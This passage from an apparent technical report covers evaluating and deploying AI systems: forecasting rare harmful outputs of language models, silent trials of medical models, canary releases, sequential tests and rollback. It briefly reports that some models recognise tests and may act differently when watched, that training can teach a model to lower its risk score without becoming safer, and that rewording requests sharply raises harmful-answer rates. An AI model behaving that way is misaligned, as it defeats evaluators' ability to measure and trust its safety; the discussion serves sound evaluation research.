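Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) got worse results in a later test, reported in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, when they applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic. They measured the probability that each of eleven open models, with between 270 million and 32 billion parameters, would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven. In one example, chosen to show a large error, they forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 others and were too low by a factor of about 60. The second set was only eight times the size of the first, so the forecast was badly wrong even without a long extrapolation.

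Schwarzer and Niekum explain how this can happen. Random variation in the ten highest scores tends to make the forecast slightly too high, which is consistent with Jones and colleagues' finding that only 34% of their forecasts were too low. But if the highest scores rise faster than a straight line, the forecast will be too low. It can also be far too low if real use includes a dangerous kind of prompt that is too rare to appear in the test set. In that case, the line may fit the ordinary prompts perfectly but doesn't account for the dangerous ones.

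As Jones and colleagues argue, a forecast for billions of queries needs only a slightly longer line on the graph, but a longer line also covers more kinds of prompt that the test set may have missed. This is a serious objection to using the method for very large numbers of queries. Their own experiments avoided much of this problem because each test set and its comparison set came from the same machine-written collection.

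A small change in a request's wording can affect the chance of a harmful answer as much as a change of subject. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without trying to trick the system being tested. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the worst of 25 rewordings. A tester who used only the original wording would have ranked the request among the safest.

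Angell and colleagues also criticise the use of one fixed sentence to represent all harmful answers. They estimate the chance of any harmful answer by importance sampling, altering the model's activations to make harmful answers more common. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing, but it requires access to the weights. They used the estimates to predict the worst result on unseen queries, with good accuracy. The prediction task was fairly easy, however, because they split rewordings of the same 309 requests at random between the test set and the unseen set, so most unseen queries had a reworded version in the test set.

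Schwarzer and Niekum instead propose training the model so that the forecast becomes more accurate. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this training reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks much less likely. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version reduced the error by a factor of about three. They tested the training on models of up to 8 billion parameters. They warn that a model may learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its reply.

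Unlike the 3/*p* rule, these forecasts have no confidence limit, and Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among the improvements still to make. They also suggest calculating elicitation probabilities on queries from real users after release. Developers could then update the forecast as people found new uses for the model, and would have some warning if the highest probabilities began to rise.

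## Running on live cases without acting on them

The limits and forecasts that a developer calculates from test cases hold only if real use resembles the tests. Shadow operation, called a silent trial in medicine, is a way to check this before anyone relies on the system.

### Why results change in use

Distribution shift takes several forms. A hospital may start admitting older patients, or a disease may become rarer. The meaning of an input can also change. If doctors once ordered a blood test only for very ill patients and now order it for everyone, the order no longer indicates serious illness. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (2026), a review of earlier reviews, also lists changes in scanners, coding systems and working routines.

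A model's alerts can become less reliable when a disease becomes rarer, even if the model still flags the same share of sick and healthy patients. Suppose it flags 85% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. About 15% of its alerts are right when 2% of patients are sick, but only about 8% are right when 1% are sick.

Live cases sometimes differ from stored data because record-keeping has changed. *From prediction to practice* (2026) describes a model that predicts which patients will miss an MRI appointment. In a 13-month silent test on 5,882 appointments, its AUROC was 0.61, compared with 0.65 on stored data. The mix of scans had changed, with prostate appointments rising from 2–3% to 5%. The model's most predictive input was the absence of a recorded reason for the appointment. The reason was missing for 13–15% of appointments between 2015 and 2019, but for only 5–6% by the time the hospital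 began acting on the predictions.

Hospital researchers usually train models on a research database of tidied records, whereas a live model gets whatever staff have entered so far. If a nurse enters a reading late and records the time she took it, the research database will contain a value that a live model could not have used at that time.

Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, measured the effect at University of Michigan Health. Their model predicts each day which inpatients will develop an infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium. Records took between a day and a week to reach the research database, so the team built a feed with a delay of under eight hours. They then ran the model silently on 26,864 hospital stays from July 2020 to June 2021. Its AUROC was 0.767, compared with 0.778 on stored records from the year before. The Brier score, the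 average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for an infection, 0 for none), worsened from 0.163 to 0.189.

To find the cause, the team later ran the model on the same year's records from the research database. Differences between the live and stored results for that year came from the route the data took to the model, and differences between the two years of stored records came from changes in patients and care. The data route explained most of the gap, even though the second year fell during the pandemic. Both Brier scores are poor for an uncommon infection. Assigning every patient the average risk would score better than 0.163 unless more than a fifth of them became infected, so the model's predictions are more useful for ranking patients than as probabilities.

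Language models' results may also change because some models can tell a test from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro often did so in the experiment that Konrad and colleagues cite, and Google has since released newer models that may be better at it. A model that recognises a test may behave the same as in real use, or better, or worse, so a tester can't assume that any error overstates the risk.

Live inputs remove much of this problem for a model that only reads a case and returns an answer. An agent that edits files or books appointments is harder to run in shadow mode, because the developer has to stop its actions from taking effect, so the run no longer matches real use.

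### How a silent trial works

Engineers first connect the system to the inputs it would receive in use. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (2026) describes a model that ran for six months on the computers of a London children's hospital and predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions to the hospital's heart services. It made each prediction on admission. Using later information would have made the predictions look more accurate than any the hospital could get in practice.

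The team then hides the outputs from the people who make the decisions, because a doctor who sees a warning may change the treatment and therefore the outcome. In Michigan, only the researchers could see the scores. For each case, the log should contain the output, the time, the software version and the inputs exactly as they arrived. It should also record when the system returned nothing, since a missing warning can be as harmful as a wrong one.

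Next, the researchers find out what happened to each patient. *Validation is not enough* (2026) reports that this typically takes 24–72 hours for a model that predicts transfer to intensive care, and 3–14 days for one that predicts sepsis. Whoever decides the correct answer shouldn't know the model's output, because it may influence them. The researchers also need to record what staff did and when, so that they can compare the model with current practice. They count a warning in the model's favour only if it came early enough to help.

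Finally, they decide whether to go ahead, make changes and repeat the trial, or stop. They should set the criteria for this decision before the trial begins. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* lists what a silent phase can test: whether the data are available on time, whether predicted risks match observed ones, and how many alerts staff would receive. All of these depend on the hospital, which supports the case for local evaluation in *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025).

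### A fault in the image files

A trial in Toronto shows how badly a model can fail after doing well offline. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage. The model estimates from ultrasound images whether a kidney has an obstruction that will need surgery, which could spare children who don't need surgery years of invasive tests. The team had 1,643 kidney scans from 294 patients. On a random fifth of these, the model had an AUROC of 0.90 and caught 92% of obstructed kidneys.

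From August to December 2020, a separate research team recorded the model's predictions on 523 new scans without telling the clinicians. The AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance. Because the model had flagged every kidney as obstructed, its sensitivity rose from 92% to 100%, which would have looked like an improvement on its own.

Kwong and colleagues noticed that the new patients were younger and that more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51. They then noticed that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Running the new images through the original processing steps didn't help, but saving them as JPEG files and loading them again raised the AUROC to 0.85. JPEG compression discards fine detail, and the model presumably depended on patterns that compression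 had left in the training images. The offline test missed the fault because its images came from the same collection as the training images.

The team had used the first trial to find and repair the fault, so 0.85 was no longer an independent result. They retrained the model on both sets of scans and ran a second silent trial on 711 more. The AUROC was 0.91, and the model flagged 97% of obstructed kidneys and correctly cleared 54% of the others. The test oracle was whether the child had surgery, which depends partly on the surgeon's judgement and the family's wishes. Some children who had not had surgery when the researchers collected the outcomes may also have needed it later.

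Silent trials can also test systems built on language models. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, tested one that reads doctors' notes for side effects of cancer immunotherapy. They measured it by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the system finds most side effects and raises few false alarms. On stored notes, it scored 0.92 for current side effects. On 884 live notes over three months, it scored 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones. Gallifant and colleagues attribute the drop to changes in the patients and in how doctors wrote their notes, but some of it may come from the scoring, because the live score also covered the severity and cause of side effects.

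Michigan's model performed almost as well in live use as it had offline, while Toronto's stopped working, and nothing in their offline scores indicated which would fail. There is still little published evidence on how medical AI performs after development. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, screened 628 papers on the question and found only 18 that qualified, most of them from wealthy countries. Studies that compared results on stored data with results in live use often found that performance dropped.

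### How many cases a trial needs

The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on how many patients had the condition. In a silent trial of 20,000 cases with a prevalence of 2%, there are 400 positives. If the model catches 85% of them, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 400) ≈ 0.035,

or 3.5 percentage points either way. For a subgroup with only 20 positives, the same formula gives about 16 points. It also gives an upper limit above 100%, a sign that the approximation is breaking down. If the model caught 17 of the 20, an exact calculation gives a range from about 62% to 97%.

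To estimate sensitivity in that subgroup to within 5 percentage points, the researchers would need about 196 positives from it. The subgroup makes up 5% of the positives, so the whole trial would need about 196,000 cases. A hospital with 20,000 cases a year would need almost ten years to collect them.

The second Toronto trial reported a sensitivity of 100% for girls, with a confidence interval from 100% to 100%, but only six of the obstructed scans came from girls. A model that catches 61% of obstructed kidneys in girls would still catch all six about 5% of the time. Kwong and colleagues also treated repeat scans of the same child as independent. The trial's 75 obstructed scans came from 28 patients, so even the overall figures are less certain than they look.

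Comparing the model with staff takes many cases as well. Suppose the 400 positives in the larger trial divide as follows:

| | Staff caught it | Staff missed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Model caught it** | 290 | 50 |
| **Model missed it** | 30 | 30 |

The model caught 340 cases and the staff 320, a difference of 5 percentage points. The margin of error is about 4.4 points, so the model is probably better, but possibly only slightly. Together they caught 370. Whether the hospital would catch that many in practice depends on how staff would respond to the warnings, especially if the model also flagged 1,960 (10%) of the 19,600 patients without the condition.

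### When someone's action changes the outcome

While a system runs silently, staff still treat patients using their own judgement. If a nurse notices the signs that triggered a warning and treatment saves the patient, the correct warning looks like a false alarm. The same can happen once staff respond to the system's alerts.

Treatment that prevents deterioration can make many correct warnings look wrong. Suppose the model flags 100 patients. Doctors who haven't seen the flags treat 60 of the patients early, and 6 of those deteriorate. Of the 40 they don't treat, 20 deteriorate. By the raw count, 26% of the warnings were right. But if the treated patients were otherwise like the untreated ones, half of all 100 would have deteriorated without treatment. The true share is probably higher, because doctors tend to treat the sickest patients first.

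Researchers can adjust for how ill each patient was, as long as the record contains what the doctors relied on. The record may leave out something a doctor acted on, such as the patient looking grey. Experts can also read each record up to the moment of the warning and judge whether the patient needed help. *AI as an intervention* recommends causal off-policy evaluation alongside silent trials. This method uses records of past decisions to estimate what would have happened if the model had guided them. One version gives extra weight to cases in which doctors did what the model would have advised, much as importance sampling weights simulated crashes. It fails if doctors never took the action the model advises for similar patients.

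Driverless cars have the same problem. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that either allows the car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. If it allows the manoeuvre and nothing else interferes, analysts can see whether danger followed. If it brakes and the car stays safe, they can't tell whether the braking was necessary. To find out, they have to take the data from before the intervention, simulate the car continuing as planned, and apply a rule fixed in advance for what counts as dangerous. They may also need to model how other road users would have reacted. During shadow operation, a human driver may do the braking, and analysts have to simulate what would have happened without it in the same way.

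Salako and Muhammad illustrate this with an invented log. In one entry, the car is 23.1 metres from an object and closing at 7.5 metres per second, and braking is correct. In the next, it is 22.4 metres away and closing at 7.3 metres per second, but braking counts as a false alarm. The car is about three seconds from a collision in both, so the label depends mainly on what the analysts think would have happened next. They warn that such reconstructions depend on the simulation and may not be definitive, but they treat the labels as correct in their statistics. Their example has 4 failures in 50,000 decisions, so changing four labels could double the number of failures or reduce it to zero.

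### What hidden outputs cannot show

A silent trial can't measure how people respond to a warning. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied a tool that uses a language model to check each visit's record for possible errors at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi (*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). OpenAI, which made the model, co-wrote the study. In an audit of 100 cases from an early version, Penda's reviewers rated 85 of the outputs 4 or 5 out of 5 and found none unsafe. A silent trial could have produced similar evidence, but it couldn't have shown that clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

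Penda redesigned the tool so that it checked every visit and interrupted the clinician only for serious concerns. Testing with users exposed further faults. At first, the advice often arrived after the clinician had explained the plan to the patient, when it was awkward to change it. In another version, dismissing one alert made the software check notes that the clinician hadn't finished writing, which triggered another alert.

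Korom and colleagues then compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the new version. Independent doctors found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. The benefit grew after Penda began encouraging clinicians to use the tool. The independent doctors judged the written records, so some of the improvement may reflect better notes. Of the patients who took part in follow-up calls, 3.8% in the group with the tool and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. This difference could be due to chance.

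People can also rely on a system too much. After their silent trial, Gallifant and colleagues had 17 research staff review notes with and without the system's help. With help, the median time per note fell from 428 to 242 seconds, and the odds of a completely correct entry rose by about 45%. Agreement between reviewers on the severity of current side effects rose from 0.22–0.51 to 0.82–0.85, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but the accuracy of their severity grades did not detectably improve. The higher agreement is not reassuring by itself, because reviewers who accept the same suggestions will agree even when the suggestions are wrong.

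A system in real use also changes the inputs it later receives. In Nairobi, the share of visits in which the tool's first response was a serious alert fell from 45% to 35% as clinicians learned to avoid the errors that triggered such alerts. An estimate of the alert burden from a silent trial would have missed this decline. Because prevented outcomes look like false alarms, a successful model can appear to get worse over time, according to research that El Arab and colleagues cite. If developers retrain the model on those records, it may learn to classify patients with clear warning signs as safe.

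### When the silent system detects danger

A silent model may correctly warn that a patient is in danger when the staff haven't noticed, but there are good reasons not to act on the warning automatically. Nobody yet knows how reliable the model is, and the first version of the Toronto model would have labelled every child as a candidate for surgery. In the worked example, the 340 correct warnings come with 1,960 false ones, some of which could lead to unnecessary tests or treatment. Acting on warnings also changes the outcomes the trial is meant to measure.

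These reasons are much weaker if someone can confirm the danger without the model. If a researcher opens a flagged record and finds a dangerously high potassium level that nobody has treated, the laboratory result is enough reason to call the ward, even if the call affects the trial's data.

The research team should therefore decide in advance who can see the outputs and how soon. The team can avoid knowingly ignoring a warning by choosing not to look at the outputs until the outcomes are known. That choice is easier to defend for hydronephrosis, where doctors follow a child over months or years, than for sepsis, which can kill within hours. For urgent conditions, a clinician who is not involved in the analysis could check the most serious warnings the same day and contact the ward if the patient's record confirms the danger. The researchers would keep those patients in the results but mark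 them, because the call may have changed what happened.

According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (2026), silent studies in the United States typically qualify for expedited ethics review. The review board must still decide whether the system counts as a medical device and require checks for bias between patient groups. The application should also include a plan for urgent warnings.

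Keeping a useful system silent for too long can also cause harm. The pandemic extended CHARTwatch's silent trial by six months. If the system caused the later 26% reduction in the risk of unanticipated death, some patients might have survived with an earlier launch, although the team could not have known this. A trial plan can include an interim analysis, with one threshold for ending the silent phase early because the model is clearly helpful and another for abandoning it. The interim threshold for success should be stricter than the final one, because each extra check gives a poor model another chance to look good by luck.

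## Releasing in steps, with monitoring and rollback

After a silent trial, people begin to act on the system's outputs. For each stage of the release, developers then have to decide how widely to deploy the system, what to measure, who can stop the release, how to roll it back, and which results would justify the next stage.

### What a stage limits

A developer can limit exposure in several ways, and each limit leaves something untested.

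| Limit on | Example | What the stage may leave untested |
|---|---|---|
| People | Two of a ward's seven medical teams | How the other teams respond to alerts |
| Places | One city | Roads and weather elsewhere |
| Hours | Weekdays from 9 to 5 | Nights, when fewer staff are on duty |
| Type of case | Adults only | Children |
| Authority to act | The system suggests and a doctor decides | Errors when nobody checks |

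Limiting how many people a system serves reduces the number of errors but not their severity. A system that sets drug doses for 1% of patients will make few errors, but one of them could be fatal. If the system only suggests doses to a doctor, it can serve every patient, and an error does harm only when the doctor misses it.

Developers can limit more things when they release an AI agent, which uses software tools to carry out tasks. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, lists the share of requests the agent handles, the users it serves, the kinds of tool it may use and how often, the data it can reach, its running time and its budget. Limiting the share of requests may be enough for an agent that only summarises documents, but one that can change records may need a person to approve each change.

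### Canary release

A canary release sends a small share of demands to the new version. It is named after the canaries that once warned miners of gas. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in Google's engineering handbook, defines the practice as a partial, time-limited deployment of a change and its evaluation.

The users who get the new version first should be chosen at random. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes how Netflix runs a canary as a controlled experiment, with some users on the new version and a comparison group on the old one. Because users are assigned at random, a busy evening or a network fault affects both groups alike, so a lasting difference between them probably comes from the software. A random share of users also has roughly the same operational profile as full use, unlike the users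 in a single city.

*Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) gives an example from Uber in which the new version goes to 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% and finally 100% of users, with a day at each stage. The comparison group is the same size as the new group until the last stage, when there is no comparison group. This makes a problem that appears only at full scale harder to trace to the new version, so a developer may want to keep a few percent of users on the old version for longer.

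Random assignment is harder in a hospital. If a nurse receives alerts for half of her patients, she may start watching the others more closely too. Randomizing whole wards or clinicians reduces this spillover, but ten wards provide much less evidence than 1,000 individually randomized patients.

Suppose a system makes a million decisions a day and fails once in 10,000. At full release, it would fail about 100 times a day. A 1% stage covers 10,000 decisions a day, so the team should expect one failure a day. The chance of seeing at least one failure within three days is

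1 − (1 − 0.0001)^30,000 ≈ 1 − e^−3 ≈ 95%.

By then, about three failures will have occurred, compared with 300 at full release.

A failure in the new version doesn't show that it is worse, because the old version fails too. If the old version fails half as often, then after three days at 1% exposure the team should expect 3 failures from the new version and 1.5 from an equal comparison group, which is too close to tell them apart. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a single test that has a 5% false-alarm rate, the team would need about 37 days and about 37 failures from the new version. At 5% exposure, the test would take about a week but involve the same 37 failures. A smaller stage therefore doesn't reduce the number of failures needed to detect the difference, but it does reduce the number that occur while the team works out what happened and switches back. Each day of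 delay adds one failure at 1% exposure and 100 at full release.

Some evidence from industry suggests that canary releases help. *Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, reports the navigation company Waze's estimate that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents, including most of those that users would notice. The estimate is the company's own, and failures of its service are usually harmless.

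### Stage gates and the authority to stop

A stage gate is a set of criteria, fixed in advance, that the system must meet before exposure grows. Zhao and colleagues' framework allows three decisions at each point: revert to the old version, stay at the current stage or move to a larger one. The simplest rule is to move on after a set time if no alarm has sounded. This rule is weak when little happens in that time, because a quiet weekend is poor evidence that the system can handle a busy Monday. The framework's power-based rule instead requires enough data to have a good chance of detecting a decline of a size the developer chose beforehand.

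Lonkar separates requirements where a good average can make up for a shortfall from those where it can't. An update must bring a worthwhile improvement on at least one main measure without reducing any protected ability by more than a set margin. It must also pass every mandatory check, such as limits on which data the agent can reach, however well it performs otherwise. If the results are inconclusive, the old version stays in use.

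The choice of measure matters as much as the threshold. Suppose one version of a hospital model sends every alert after 10 minutes, while another sends 95% of them after one minute and the rest after 181 minutes. Both delays average 10 minutes, but the second version could leave one patient in twenty waiting three hours. Lindon and colleagues found averages too narrow for the same reason. Netflix's engineers regard rare but very long waits for a film to start as a serious fault, so the tests Lindon and colleagues use compare the whole distribution of waiting times.

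Someone also needs clear authority to stop the stage. Lonkar recommends specifying in advance who has that authority and under what conditions they should use it. In a hospital, one of these people should be on duty whenever the system is running, since a fault at night can't wait for the project committee to meet. It makes sense to let one person stop the system but require several to restart it, because an unnecessary pause usually does less harm than continuing an unsafe stage.

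### Checking the results while they arrive

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is designed for a single look at the data. A team running a canary wants to look constantly, because every hour of delay exposes more people to a possible fault. But each look is another chance for random variation to resemble a real difference. If the two versions are identical and a team tests at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches of data, it will raise a false alarm about 19% of the time. Lindon and colleagues saw Netflix developers test repeatedly like this, which raised too many false alarms and sent the developers looking for faults that didn't exist.

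Checking results repeatedly can also make a bad system appear safe. To claim with 95% confidence that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, a team needs 2,995 demands with no failures, about 4,740 with one or about 6,300 with two. If the team responds to a first or second failure by extending the test to the next total, the system gets three chances to pass. A system with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 then has about a 9% chance of passing, instead of the intended 5%.

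Sequential tests correct for repeated checking by requiring stronger evidence. The sequential probability ratio test keeps a running score that starts at 1. Suppose the old version fails once in 10,000 decisions, and the team wants to catch a new one that fails five times as often. Each failure multiplies the score by 5, and each success multiplies it by about 0.9996 (0.9995 / 0.9999). The team stops the release if the score reaches 20.

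If the new version is as good as the old one, the score doesn't grow on average, like a gambler's money in a fair game. The chance that it ever reaches 20 times its starting value is therefore at most 1 in 20, however often the team checks it. Two failures within the first 550 or so decisions would trigger the alarm. After a full day of the 1% stage, it would take five failures. Zhao and colleagues use a variant that considers many possible differences instead of a single fivefold one.

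Lindon and colleagues report two cases in which Netflix's sequential tests caught a faulty release. One test detected slower starts after about 65 seconds, and the other a drop in successful starts after about 11 seconds. The company's earlier method would have taken 30 minutes or more. Netflix could act this quickly because it collects many events each second. A ward that gets two or three alerts a day would need far longer to detect a similar change.

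Sequential tests need more data than ordinary tests for the same precision. With 10,000 observations, the ordinary method that Lindon and colleagues start from estimates the share of waits below any given length to within 1.4 percentage points, and their sequential version to within 2.8. The sequential version therefore needs roughly four times as many observations to be equally precise. They also add a rule for ending a test that finds no difference. The developer chooses in advance a difference too small to matter, and the test stops once the data rule out anything larger.

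Like the 3/*p* rule, sequential tests can give wrong results when events are not independent, as when twenty crashes come from one faulty phone. When Zhao and colleagues checked a week of real data every hour, treating such events as independent raised the false-alarm rate. Adjusting for the dependence between events from the same user brought the rate below 5%.

Failure rates may also vary with the time of day. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) describes a test that compares counts from each version and allows their rates to change over time. If the two groups are the same size and the versions are equally good, each new error is equally likely to come from either version at any time of day.

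### A budget for harm

A sequential test can tell a team when to stop but not how large the next group should be. Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, propose an algorithm that chooses the size. The developer first sets a budget *B*, the most extra harm the release may cause compared with keeping the old version, and a tolerated probability δ of exceeding it. The algorithm then divides δ among the stages. If stage *t* has a probability of at most Δ*t* of exhausting the budget, given that earlier stages haven't already done so, the whole release stays within δ as long as

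(1 − Δ1)(1 − Δ2) … (1 − Δ*T*) ≥ 1 − δ,

where *T* is the number of stages. With equal shares, Δ = 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/*T*). For δ = 0.05 and five stages, this gives 1 − 0.95^(1/5) ≈ 0.0102, so each stage may have about a 1% chance of exhausting the budget.

Before each stage, the algorithm does the following:

1. It uses the results so far to estimate the average outcome under each version and how uncertain each estimate is.
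2. It predicts the total harm, including harm already done, for a next group of any size.
3. It picks the largest group for which the chance of exceeding the budget is at most Δ*t*, up to half of the people available.
4. If no group is small enough, it gives the new version to nobody.

With normally distributed outcomes, step 3 amounts to finding the largest group for which

expected total harm + *z* × its standard deviation ≤ *B*.

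For Δ*t* = 0.0102, *z* is about 2.32.

Take an invented hospital network that will tolerate 500 extra false alarms while it releases a new model in five stages. Before the release, its best guess is that the new model causes no extra false alarms per patient, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Under either model, the number of false alarms varies between patients with a standard deviation of 1. The first group can then have about 430 patients. With an equally large comparison group, the limit for the second group depends on what happens in the first:

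| Extra false alarms per patient in the first group | Largest second group |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 1,500 |
| 0.5 | about 340 |
| 1.0 | about 5 |

The first group's size depends heavily on the initial guess about the new version. Li and colleagues' simulations start with almost no knowledge of it. With *B* = 500, δ = 0.05 and ten equal stages, their formula would allow the new version to reach only 13 of the first 500 people.

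The risk limit was tested in 5,000 simulated releases for each of five kinds of outcome. For four of these, the release exceeded its budget about 1.2% of the time, within the permitted 5%. The printed settings make the new version harmful in two of the four and beneficial in the other two, which is probably a sign error because the results were so similar. In the fifth, the new version became more harmful at each stage, and the method failed to keep the risk within the limit. The algorithm predicts the next stage from earlier ones, so it will underestimate the harm if the first users are unusually easy to serve.

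Li and colleagues also applied it to a six-stage release at LinkedIn, where one of them works. They had only group averages, so they simulated the individual results. One version of the algorithm, which saved some of the budget for later stages, produced a schedule roughly like the one LinkedIn's staff had chosen. This suggests that the method gives sensible group sizes, but can't show that the method would have prevented harm.

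The standard version of the algorithm has a further problem in high-stakes use. It adds up the differences between the two versions of the model, so benefits to some people cancel out harm to others. A model that spares 100 patients a false alarm but causes false alarms for 90 others would use none of the budget. Li and colleagues offer a more general version of the algorithm that lets the developer choose how to count the harm from each outcome. It usually gives smaller groups and requires more computation. The algorithm also limits each group to half the people available, so it does not cover the final step to full release.

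### Rolling back

The easiest way to roll back is with a switch that sends every demand to the old version. Zhao and colleagues use a feature flag, a setting that turns a piece of code on or off without a new release. This works only if the old version stays installed and compatible with everything it interacts with. If the new version has saved records in a new format, the old one may be unable to read them.

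Lonkar recommends testing rollback in advance. Rollback may involve restoring the agent's earlier memory, tools and settings, and reversing changes to stored data. If the fallback is for people to do the work, enough trained staff must be available to take over. A hospital that has reassigned the nurses who used to check patients may take weeks to restore the old level of care after switching off its model.

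*Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested rollback on a simulated robot arm by disturbing its operation after a new version had gone live. Rollback succeeded in 79.8% of these cases. The failures are a good reason to rehearse rollback before relying on it, though results from a simulated arm can't show how often it would fail elsewhere.

Even a perfect rollback can't undo what the system has already done, such as giving a drug dose, publishing a medical record or making a payment that the recipient has spent. Lonkar advises developers to identify such acts before the release and control them more strictly, for example by requiring a person's approval. For some acts, such as payments, the developer can prepare a second act that partly compensates for the first. Otherwise the only protection is to prevent the act, so a promise of quick rollback doesn't justify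 giving a system authority over that act.

### Updates to AI agents

Irreversible acts are a greater concern with agents because agents can take many steps before anyone sees the result. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, that a small early mistake can lead to serious actions later. An agent might misread a customer's name, then retrieve the wrong account and close it. Qi and colleagues therefore recommend that release criteria cover both the agent's final answer and how it got there, including how often it broke a rule.

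Some agents rewrite their own instructions or memory. Lonkar would freeze each proposed update before testing it and forbid further changes during the canary, so that the version in use is the one that passed the tests. The tests should also compare each update with a fixed reference version. If each update only has to be within one percentage point of its predecessor, ten updates can lose ten points without any of them failing a gate.

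Lonkar's own experiment used only simulated data. When the grader overrated updates by 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1, uncorrected tests accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 series. Checking the grader against a more trusted one eliminated these errors. But with 5,000 cases for the test and another 5,000 for the check, the corrected method accepted only 53% to 76% of the good updates. It needed 20,000 of each to accept them all, which would be very expensive if people had to grade the answers.

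Qin and colleagues compared staged updates with immediate replacement for a robot arm over six rounds. The arm can't follow two versions at once, so in the staged updates each new version went through a simulator test and shadow operation before taking control. By the last round, immediate replacement had put an unsafe version into use in 60% of runs, while staging had done so in none. Shadow operation mattered because the simulator test alone missed 40% of the faults. But the researchers planted the faults and designed their checks around the same kinds of fault, so the method may do worse against unexpected ones.

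On average, the arm completed 65.5% of its tasks with no updates, 67.4% with staged updates and 72.9% with immediate replacement. These averages suggest that staging kept only about a quarter of the improvement, although the researchers say it preserved most of it. The difference between staged updates and immediate replacement could be due to chance, but a developer should expect staging to perform somewhat worse.

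### Harm that early stages miss

Releasing a model in stages limits harm only if the harm stays within the group exposed to it. Li and colleagues assume that one person's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome, but this is often false. If a navigation app sends 1% of drivers down a side street, they may all save time, but sending everyone there causes a jam. Harm can also fall on the comparison group. If a new hospital model moves more of its patients into intensive care, leaving fewer beds for the comparison group, that group will do worse and the model will look better than it is.

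Delayed harm can appear too late for a gate to catch. Under Zhao and colleagues' five-day schedule, the system that fails 100 times a day at full release would fail about 2,700 times before the first report arrived if each failure took 30 days to come to light. A stage should therefore last at least as long as the harm takes to appear, plus the time needed to collect enough cases.

Unreported harm also slows detection. If users report only one failure in ten, the 1% stage must run for 30 days instead of three to have a 95% chance of producing a report. Automatic records also miss some failures. Netflix's measure of how long a film takes to start leaves out films that never start, so the company also counts successful starts. A hospital that measures how quickly doctors respond to alerts needs a separate way to find patients who should have triggered an alert but didn't.

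Small early stages are unlikely to reveal very rare catastrophes. Suppose the system causes a disaster once in 10 million decisions. Three days at 1% exposure would have only a 0.3% chance of revealing it, but at full release the team should expect a disaster every ten days. The harm budget doesn't solve this. If each disaster counts as a million units of harm, the average is 0.1 units per decision, yet almost every early stage will record none. The algorithm will then treat the new version as harmless and keep expanding the release to larger groups.

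## How much safe operation justifies the next step

A harm budget can't guide a release if the feared event is so rare that the early stages will probably pass without it. The developer then has only a record of safe operation, and must decide how much more operation that record justifies. Bishop and colleagues study a common approach they call confidence bootstrapping. Some initial confidence justifies a little operation, and if that operation goes well, the added confidence justifies more. Developers of driverless cars already expand this way. Bishop and colleagues calculate how fast they can do so without exceeding a chosen risk.

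One approach is to estimate how likely the system is to get through a definite amount of future operation without a mishap, rather than how often it fails. The assessor can define a mishap as a fatal crash, any crash, or a breach of a safety limit such as a minimum distance, as long as the definition stays the same throughout. This is a more modest claim than the one that takes 275 million miles of driving to support, and it needs much less evidence.

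### The worst case

The method needs two inputs. *P* is the assessor's probability, before operation begins, that the system has no dangerous fault and so will never cause a mishap. *T* is the number of demands the system has since handled without a mishap. The method then gives the lowest chance, consistent with *P*, that the next *kT* demands will also be free of mishaps.

Suppose the system does have a fault, and let *x* be the chance that it gets through *T* demands anyway. If the demands are independent, it gets through the next *kT* with probability *x*^*k*. The chance that the system, faulty or not, gets through the first *T* demands is *P* + (1 − *P*)*x*. The chance that it gets through all (*k* + 1)*T* is *P* + (1 − *P*)*x*^(*k*+1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of a clean future after a clean past:

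(*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*^(*k*+1)) / (*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*).

Nobody knows *x*, so the method uses the value between 0 and 1 that makes this fraction smallest. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, explain why the worst value lies in the middle, where a fault could plausibly have caused no mishap so far but still cause one soon. A fault that causes frequent mishaps (*x* near 0) would almost certainly have caused one already, and a fault that hardly ever causes one (*x* near 1) will probably not do so in the next *kT* demands either.

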